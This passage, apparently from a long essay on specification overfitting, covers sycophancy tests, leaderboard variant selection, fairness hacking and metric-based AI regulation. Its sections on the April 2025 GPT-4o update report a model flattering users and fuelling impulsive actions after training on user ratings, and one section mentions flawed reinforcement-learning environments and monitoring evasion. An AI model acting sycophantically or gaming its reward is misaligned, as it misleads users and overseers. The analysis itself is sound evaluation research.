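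But the researchers held out only models. They chose each subset of images because the pattern reversed on it, then measured the reversal on the same images. This shows that another model of a similar kind would probably follow the reversed pattern on these images, but it doesn't show that the images belong to a group that will recur among new patients.

Wrong labels could also produce a reversal. If images in a two-class task have the wrong labels, a model that classifies 70% of them correctly will agree with the labels on 30%, while a model that classifies 90% correctly will agree on only 10%, so the better model gets a lower score. The comparison with the most misclassified images doesn't fully exclude this, since it selects images that nearly every model gets wrong, not those that only the better models get wrong. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites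 a related finding by Sanyal and colleagues that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

The chest X-rays offer some evidence of a real group. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest. Labels for less common pleural conditions appeared on 68% of the images in the selected subset and 61% of all the images. This difference is modest and leaves most of the subset unexplained. The share of healthy X-rays was almost the same in both, so the reversal didn't come simply from choosing more images of one class.

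On other datasets, the researchers had language and vision models describe how the selected images differed, but the descriptions were inconsistent. They note that models may rely on features that people can't see or describe. Even if so, nobody can look for the same group in new data without a rule for membership. Vision-language models that had not been trained for these tasks showed no reversal on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. This doesn't settle the question either, because the original setting may have been no more familiar to them than the new one.

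Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of case, but in the conference version they write only that it "can be" one. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show that improving any particular model caused a loss. To test for this, researchers could turn a pattern such as the one for pleural conditions into a rule, collect new X-rays that fit it, have experts check the labels, and compare a model's accuracy on those X-rays before and after optimisation.

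## Evidence from released systems and public rankings

Most of the evidence about commercial products also comes from studies of finished models. Companies rarely publish the full training objective, and they change many things between versions, so outsiders can't compare a product with an otherwise identical one trained without a particular optimisation. But competition for users and for places in public rankings puts developers under pressure to improve their metrics. A mistake can reach hundreds of millions of people.

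### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

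Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the new version because of the good scores, despite the experts' unease.

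The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included the same kind of rating. A user who enjoys flattery will reward it both in training and in the test. In the earlier M = V + E model, the test is a second metric whose errors are closely correlated with the first metric's errors, so the two scores can agree while both overstate quality.

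In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second explanation was more cautious. The update had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. If user approval is the optimised metric and frankness is a second specification, this is probably specification overfitting, but OpenAI published no sycophancy scores from before and after the update and no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

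A sycophancy score would have been the obvious second metric, but it did not exist in time. OpenAI did have the testers' comments, but it's unclear how much weight they deserved. Experts may have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and nobody has published how often their doubts are right.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early.

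### How developers test for sycophancy now

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI graded the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. Because the model was trained on a sycophancy grade, part of this drop could come from fitting the grader more closely. Early measurements on real traffic are more reassuring, with 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying ones, although a grader with the same flaws could overstate that improvement too.

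The same document also breaks down results on refusing to produce forbidden content by type. The standard GPT-5 model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crimes, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. An average over all categories could have hidden the declines. OpenAI published them on the day of the release and promised improvements.

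Anthropic found that two sycophancy tests can give very different impressions of its Claude models. In one, described in a post about users' wellbeing, a model played a user over dozens of exchanges while another model graded the replies. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. In the other test, the new models had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun. Opus corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases, Sonnet in 16.5% and Haiku in 37%.

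The second test is harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. The test's percentages are also hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. But the ranking of the three models is informative. Anthropic trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced that tendency in Opus. Anthropic describes the result as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

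A developer who measured only sycophancy could produce a needlessly harsh model. Anthropic reported both sycophancy and "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, for Claude Sonnet 5. Sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but wet blanket responses were slightly more common.

Breaking results down by topic can also help. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09).

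Anthropic found that users disputed Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users disputed its answers and 9% of those where they didn't. But the extra disagreement explains very little of the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. If those two rates applied to every topic, it would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9 = 0.54). Something else about these conversations, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel, must matter more.

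Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems that imitated the ways users push back. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and did better in other areas too. The company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many things change between models. The subgroup result came from conversations with models already in use, so it could guide only the training of later models.

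### Choosing the best of many variants

Some developers also optimise for public rankings. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πᵢ and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

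*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these comparisons and found that the Arena let some companies privately test several unreleased variants and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

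Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, as with the selection effects described earlier, but the size of the inflation is disputed. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 variants raised it by about 50. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation between variants of about 65 points, and the second about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a reply to the simulation, makes the related objection that the outcome depends entirely on the chosen variance. It also reports a simulation of 50 identical submissions in which the score differences were negligible.

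Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 20 points in either direction, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. The inflation would be much smaller with many more votes per model, which may explain why the reply found so little.

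Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Part of such a difference may be luck, but part may be a real difference in how much voters like the answers. A company that picks the better-liked version has not cheated anyone, but readers can't tell how many versions it tried.

The operators, now called Arena, replied that the 100-point claim came from a simulation with an arbitrary variance, not from Arena data. They also said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the selection of the highest-scoring variant. He is right, but how much that selection inflates the published score depends on which votes the score uses. Using only votes collected after the choice would remove the inflation due to luck, but not the inflation due to a lasting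 fit to the tastes of Arena voters.

The two sides also disagree about how much open models benefit from the platform. Arena says that the paper gives open models a share of 8.8% and that the correct share is 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with public weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the operators were reviewing some of the paper's recommendations, including a fairer way of choosing which models users see.

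Companies that take part in many comparisons also collect many of the users' prompts. This matters because prompts recur. Of those that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how useful such data could be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the Arena:

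| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. A judge model compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. MMLU is a poor test of that claim, since a model could become much better at answering open questions without knowing more facts. The fall is also small and doesn't grow with the amount of Arena data, and the researchers trained each version only once. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly raise a score on Arena-like prompts, but it is weak evidence that the data harms performance elsewhere.

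Here only some people had the second metric before release. A company with 27 private variants can compare the variants' Arena scores with its own results on other tests, but the public sees a single score.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta's Llama 4 shows why the public needs to know which version of a model a score describes. In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good to them. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, TechCrunch noted that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the public one. When the Arena later ranked the public version, it came well below second place, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

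Applying the same metric to the model Meta released was enough to expose the problem. Meta could have obtained that score before the launch, but the public got it only afterwards. The comparison doesn't show that tuning for conversation made Maverick worse at anything else, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show that Meta picked the leaderboard version from the 27 private variants, though Meta tested those shortly before the launch.

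### Style and type of question

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or more neatly formatted. In August 2024 the Arena's operators introduced a correction for this, called style control. It adds features such as length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the model becomes

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γz

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

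where γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. Suppose that two models are equally strong, A's answers are always twice as long as B's, and γ is 1. Then z is 1/3, and A wins about 58% of the time. The ordinary ranking would give A a lead of about 58 points, while the corrected one would show a tie.

In the operators' first analysis, length mattered more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction can also remove credit for useful information that makes an answer longer, so the corrected ranking isn't necessarily the true one. A large difference between the two rankings is best treated as a reason to read the answers. The operators can calculate both rankings from the same votes, so they could run this check on a private variant before its release.

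The mix of prompt types also affects the ranking. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which model B beats model D in 90% of comparisons on one type of prompt but only 20% on another. B wins 76% of comparisons overall if 80% of the prompts are of the first type, but only 34% if 20% are. D overtakes B once the first type makes up less than about 43% of the prompts, even though neither model has changed.

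The Arena's prompts have shifted in this way. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and mathematics and coding became more common. A model that left the leaderboard early keeps a score based on the old mix of prompts. In the simulation, removing D halfway through changed the order of all the models, including those that remained. Separate rankings by language and subject reduce this problem, and they let a reader who needs a coding assistant ignore votes on poetry prompts. But each ranking has fewer votes, so differences between neighbouring models are less certain.

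### Translation systems tuned to automatic metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a public contest in which teams translate the same new texts. It ranks the systems with automatic metrics and regularly checks those scores by having professional annotators mark the errors in a selection of the translations.

Teams can optimise for the automatic metrics without retraining anything. Their system writes many candidate translations, and a metric picks the best. One way is to choose the candidate with the highest estimated quality. Another, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, chooses the one that is most similar on average to all the others:

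chosen translation = candidate c with the highest average of metric(c, c′) over the other candidates c′

Either method can find a better translation, or one that happens to suit the metric.

A second metric does not always reveal overfitting to the first. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings. Neural metrics overrated translations chosen with the same metric, and also those chosen with other neural metrics. These metrics are trained on similar human ratings, so they probably share some errors, like the judges in Kohli's experiment. Translations chosen with several metrics together did better in human evaluation than those chosen with one.

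In both 2024 and 2025, the WMT organisers said that the human evaluation would supersede the automatic ranking, and in 2025 they warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that re-rank their candidate translations. Tencent, which had trained its 2025 entry partly on the scores of an automatic metric, announced first place in 30 of 31 language pairs. The human evaluation covered only about half of the pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in those.

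The second metric in this case, human judgement, was not available when Tencent made its announcement, though a company can pay annotators to check a sample before a release. The change in ranking suggests that the automatic scores overstated the quality of Tencent's system compared with its rivals. It doesn't show that the tuning made the translations worse. Testing that would require human ratings of the same system without the tuning.

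### Separating knowledge from guessing

Two metrics can also reveal a difference that doesn't come from a leaderboard's voters or judges. Many tests of factual knowledge report only accuracy, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", and guessing can only raise a model's score.

The GPT-5 system card shows how much this can conceal. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI compared two small models without access to the web:

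| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The last column is 100% minus the published figures. The older model is slightly better by accuracy alone, but it answered almost everything and was usually wrong, while the newer one declined to answer about half of the questions. OpenAI published both metrics at release, so users could see the difference immediately.

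AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a similar measure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

By this formula, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 75/76, or about 99%, and the newer model's 26/78, or 33%.

A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Readers need accuracy as well, because

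share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose one invented model gets 60% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 60%, so it answers 24% of all questions wrongly. A second gets 30% right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, so it answers 7% wrongly and leaves 63% unanswered. The first model is more useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but the second is more useful if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm, as it might in medicine.

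Rates like these do not show why two models differ, such as the pair that OpenAI compared. Training that rewarded accuracy alone could produce a high rate, but so could different instructions or effort settings, or a deliberate choice to offer a best guess. The rates also come from different sets of questions, because each model's rate counts only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and a model that knows more is left with harder ones. To find out whether optimising for accuracy increases guessing, a developer would need to measure both metrics on the same questions before and after that training. Any developer can do this before a release, since it requires only questions with known answers and a count of how often the model declines.

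## Surveys of research practice and the legal use of metrics

Many checks for hidden losses take little work, such as counting how often a model declines to answer. Roth and colleagues surveyed whether published research includes such checks. They took papers that propose a specification metric or try to improve one, and recorded which results each paper reported.

### What 74 influential papers reported

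The researchers searched 17 major conferences and journals for titles that matched pairs of keywords such as "improve" and "fair". They found 1,172 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 and, after reading the abstracts, judged 442 relevant. To keep the work manageable, they took the five most cited papers from each year in each of three areas: language, vision and everything else. After they removed papers that didn't fit, 74 remained.

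| Class of evaluation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No overfitting analysis | 26 | 35% |
| Several specification metrics | 42 | 57% |
| Close look at task performance | 4 | 5% |
| Both | 2 | 3% |

Of the 74 papers, 62 tried to improve a metric and so could have caused specification overfitting. Sixteen of those 62 did not analyze overfitting, and six did not report ordinary task performance.

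Most researchers therefore reported a second specification metric, but only six papers in the sample went beyond a single task score. A loss like the one on the housing association's rare messages could easily have gone unnoticed in the other 68 papers.

These figures describe what researchers reported, not how often optimisation did damage. A model scored on one metric may have improved on it without getting worse on anything else, and a model scored on five may have got worse on a sixth that nobody measured. To estimate how common specification overfitting is, researchers would have to retrain the models from a representative set of papers and score them on metrics that the papers left out.

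The survey also counts any two specification metrics as an analysis, even two similar types of attack on an image classifier, although a second metric that shares the first one's errors reveals little. The highly cited papers it sampled may not be typical. The sample gives every year about the same weight and ends before developers began training language models on rubrics, so the percentages are weak evidence about current practice.

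The 74 papers gave even less guidance on what to do with the results. Fifty-nine did not discuss how developers should use the metric. Some of the other 15 said only that it should supplement ordinary evaluation, or left the decision to experts. The CrowS-Pairs paper, which introduced a test for stereotypes in language models, warned developers not to train on the test. Roth and colleagues found only one paper with a concrete procedure, a heart disease study by Pfohl and others, which advised developers to calibrate the model for each group and then set the treatment thresholds.

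Roth and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a metric explain how it differs from the requirement, and that reviewers not treat such admissions as a weakness. They also suggest holding out whole metrics during development, as the BELUGA experiments held out types of test.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests when comparing models. This suggests that even when readers are given several metrics, they often can't tell a real loss from noise. The review doesn't show whether researchers now report more metrics than they did in 2023.

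### One model with 28 fairness scores

An evaluation that looks thorough can still mislead if someone chooses the groups or the test data after seeing the results. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) measured how much such choices can change the fairness score of the same model.

Researchers used US census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They trained 61,440 models by combining different options for nine design decisions, such as the type of model and whether to group ages into bands. Their metric was the equalised odds difference, the larger of the gaps between racial groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates. Zero means no gap and 1 is the worst possible score.

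They then evaluated every model in 28 ways, by combining three choices:

- They compared white people with all minorities merged into one group, or compared every pair of groups and took the largest gap.
- They kept or left out groups that the developer had already dropped from the training data.
- They used the full test data or one of six parts of it, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens.

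For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full test data with all groups kept separate. Its scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.48 in the 14 evaluations that merged the minorities and from 0.33 to 1.00 in the 14 that kept them separate. A developer who needed a score below 0.1 could have chosen any of eight evaluations in which the model scored 0.02.

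Merging groups is an effective way to shrink the largest reported gap because the merged group's rate is an average of the original groups' rates. Suppose that a model correctly identifies 80% of insured white people, 95% in one minority group and 65% in another of equal size. The largest gap between any two groups is 30 percentage points. If the evaluator merges the two minority groups, their combined rate is 80% and the gap disappears. On the same data, merging can never widen the largest gap.

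Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of such choices "fairness hacking". The spread they found is better read as the range of results a dishonest evaluator could choose from than as the uncertainty an honest evaluator faces. Some of the 28 evaluations measure different things, since a model may really treat people more equally in one city than in another. Chance probably explains part of the spread too. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the data, and a rate can easily be 0% or 100% in a group that small.

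### The least fair model on a lucky split

Developers can also mislead themselves when choosing among models. In the United States, a lender whose policy disadvantages a protected group may be liable if a less discriminatory policy would serve the same business purpose. Lenders therefore have reason to search through many models for one with a small disparity. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn in *D-Hacking* that the chosen model's small disparity may be due only to chance in the data.

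They trained four common types of classifier on mortgage records from Boston, using a method meant to equalise the rates of positive predictions for men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the records into training and test data. The second column of results comes from the division that was kindest to logistic regression:

| Type of model | Average disparity over ten splits | Disparity on one chosen split |
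|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

On average, logistic regression was by far the least fair model, but a developer who reported only the chosen split could present it as the fairest. On a second dataset, of German credit applicants, the four models' average disparities were all between 8% and 9.3%, but on logistic regression's best split its disparity was 0.8%, less than a quarter of any other model's.

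Testing on several splits would have exposed both results, but it would not help if the model later serves a different population, where its disparity can rise without anyone cheating. When Black and colleagues trained and tested on records from central Boston, random forest had the smallest disparity, at 1.0%. On records from a more rural area nearby, its disparity rose to 5.9%, while the support vector machine's was 2.7%.

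### Fixing the choices or reporting them all

Evaluators can limit selective reporting by committing to their metric, groups and test data before they see any results. Black and colleagues recommend that companies register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. They point out that US courts already expect people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not just the result of chance or a convenient choice of measurement. They argue that companies that claim their models are fair should have to meet a similar standard.

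However, registration does not improve a bad choice. A company could register a plan to compare white people with everyone else and then follow it. Simson and colleagues propose reporting all the plausible variants, a method known in psychology as multiverse analysis. Anyone reading the 28 scores would see that the low ones depend on merging the minorities. Recalculating a score for a finished model takes little computation because it requires no retraining. Retraining under every combination of design decisions takes far more, but Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important decisions.

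Somebody still has to decide which variants are plausible, and a company could pad the list with ones that make its results look good. The two remedies work best together, with the evaluator naming one main analysis in advance, as the auditing protocol *KAISEN* does, and publishing the variants beside it.

### Standards under the EU's AI Act

If a law prescribes a metric, companies can't choose another that suits them better, but they then have a strong reason to optimise the prescribed one. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, shows how this can happen even when the law itself names few metrics.

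The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be suitably accurate and robust, and their developers to look for bias in the data. It mostly doesn't specify how to measure these things. The European Commission asks standards organisations to work that out, and publishes references to the resulting "harmonised standards" in the EU's official journal. If a system meets one of these standards, authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). If no suitable standards appear, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications".

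Roth and colleagues argue that this arrangement assumes both that some metric can accurately measure each requirement and that adapting a system until it passes will not make it worse in other ways. The BELUGA reading models are a clear counterexample to the second assumption, because they learned to pass most of their tests while losing nearly all their ability to answer ordinary questions. The Act does not tell developers how to fix a system that fails a test, so they could train on something close to the test itself. Roth and colleagues worry that people harmed by such a system would struggle to win compensation, because compliance with the standards would count in the company's favour.

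The worry is reasonable, but it depends on what the standards contain. The presumption covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, and a developer may need several standards to cover robustness alone. The Act requires accuracy as well as robustness, so a filter that labels every comment the same way should not pass. A standard also doesn't have to set a score. The first one the European standards bodies released for public comment, in October 2025, concerned quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing and checking its systems, and a company can follow good procedures while using bad metrics.

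The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the harmonised standards. Under the Act as passed, most rules for high-risk systems would apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making that date depend on when standards are available, with December 2027 as the latest start for uses such as hiring and credit. There has therefore been little experience to show whether companies overfit to the standards.

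Fixed metrics also have advantages. Companies can plan for a test they know in advance, and regulators can compare products. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created ImageNet-C, hoped that a common benchmark would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Simson and colleagues' 28 scores show what can happen without a common benchmark. Regulators could keep most of these advantages by publishing a fixed set of metrics for compliance and also running held-out tests that change each year.

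### New York's hiring audits

New York City went further and prescribed a formula. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The audit calculates

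impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city requires these ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The combined ratios would expose a tool that selects only black men and white women.

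In other respects, the formula is narrow. It does not measure whether the tool picks suitable people, so a lottery would have an expected ratio close to 1 for every group. It does not cover age or disability. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and report the group's selection rate. In some circumstances, an employer may also rely on data from other employers that use the same tool, which may be a poor guide to its own applicants.

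The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit because of a low ratio, which removes some of the pressure to optimise the metric. But the US agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so sellers of hiring tools may still aim for 0.8.

The evidence so far concerns compliance more than fairness. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. An employer that leaves the final decision to a person may conclude that it doesn't have to publish anything.

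This makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring tools in general. An employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't apply. If many do so, the published ratios will be better than the typical ratio, even if every audit is correct. The same selection effect makes logistic regression look better than it is when only a lucky split is reported, but here the missing results belong to other companies.

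The city did little to find the missing audits. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer, which would require data on applicants from before and after the law, including from employers that published nothing.

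### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

Laws also use metrics to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the Commission can change the threshold and add other indicators. Caputo (2025) objected in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume capability comes mainly from the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

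A similar dispute broke out in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure of pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by their perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, token) that actually came next, then

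loss = average of −log p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki chose this measure because most other training methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

He also published OpenAI's own results, going back to GPT-3.5. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

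Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Perplexity has one clear advantage over a count of calculations, which is that a better-trained model will have a lower perplexity even if its training took no more calculations. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that broadly welcomes the idea, quotes two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. One calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits, and the other, speaking personally, considers it much better than computing power alone.

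Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, sets out his three objections.

His first is that pretraining loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI models by their loss and by a score for overall capability. The table combines his figures with the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 in Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

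| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite coming out almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3, which makes perplexity more informative about recent models, but a limit on loss would still miss gains from later training.

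Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily game the limit. A cap on capability would give developers a reason to understate how good their model is, whereas elsewhere in this field they want to overstate it. Kaplan argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as strong.

Even honest companies would find it hard to compare their figures. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and the number of tokens affects the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity about 7.4. If the other uses 800 tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference,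 but companies would also have to agree on the test text and make sure that nobody had trained on it.

The third objection, which comes closest to specification overfitting, is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could stay within the limit on loss while its models became harder to control, which is the outcome the limit is supposed to prevent. This is a prediction, since no company has yet trained under such a limit.

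Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, roughly estimates how much a cap might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this estimate carries over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because companies trained these models without a cap, and a company that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

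The two companies disagree less than this list suggests, because OpenAI never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan wants companies to also track a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The capability score would have shown the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. These measures have weaknesses too, since a company could try to stay under a limit by testing its models half-heartedly. Averaging the measures could also hide a dangerous result on one of them. Stopping when any measure reached its limit would prevent that, but then one faulty measure could hold up a model for no good reason.
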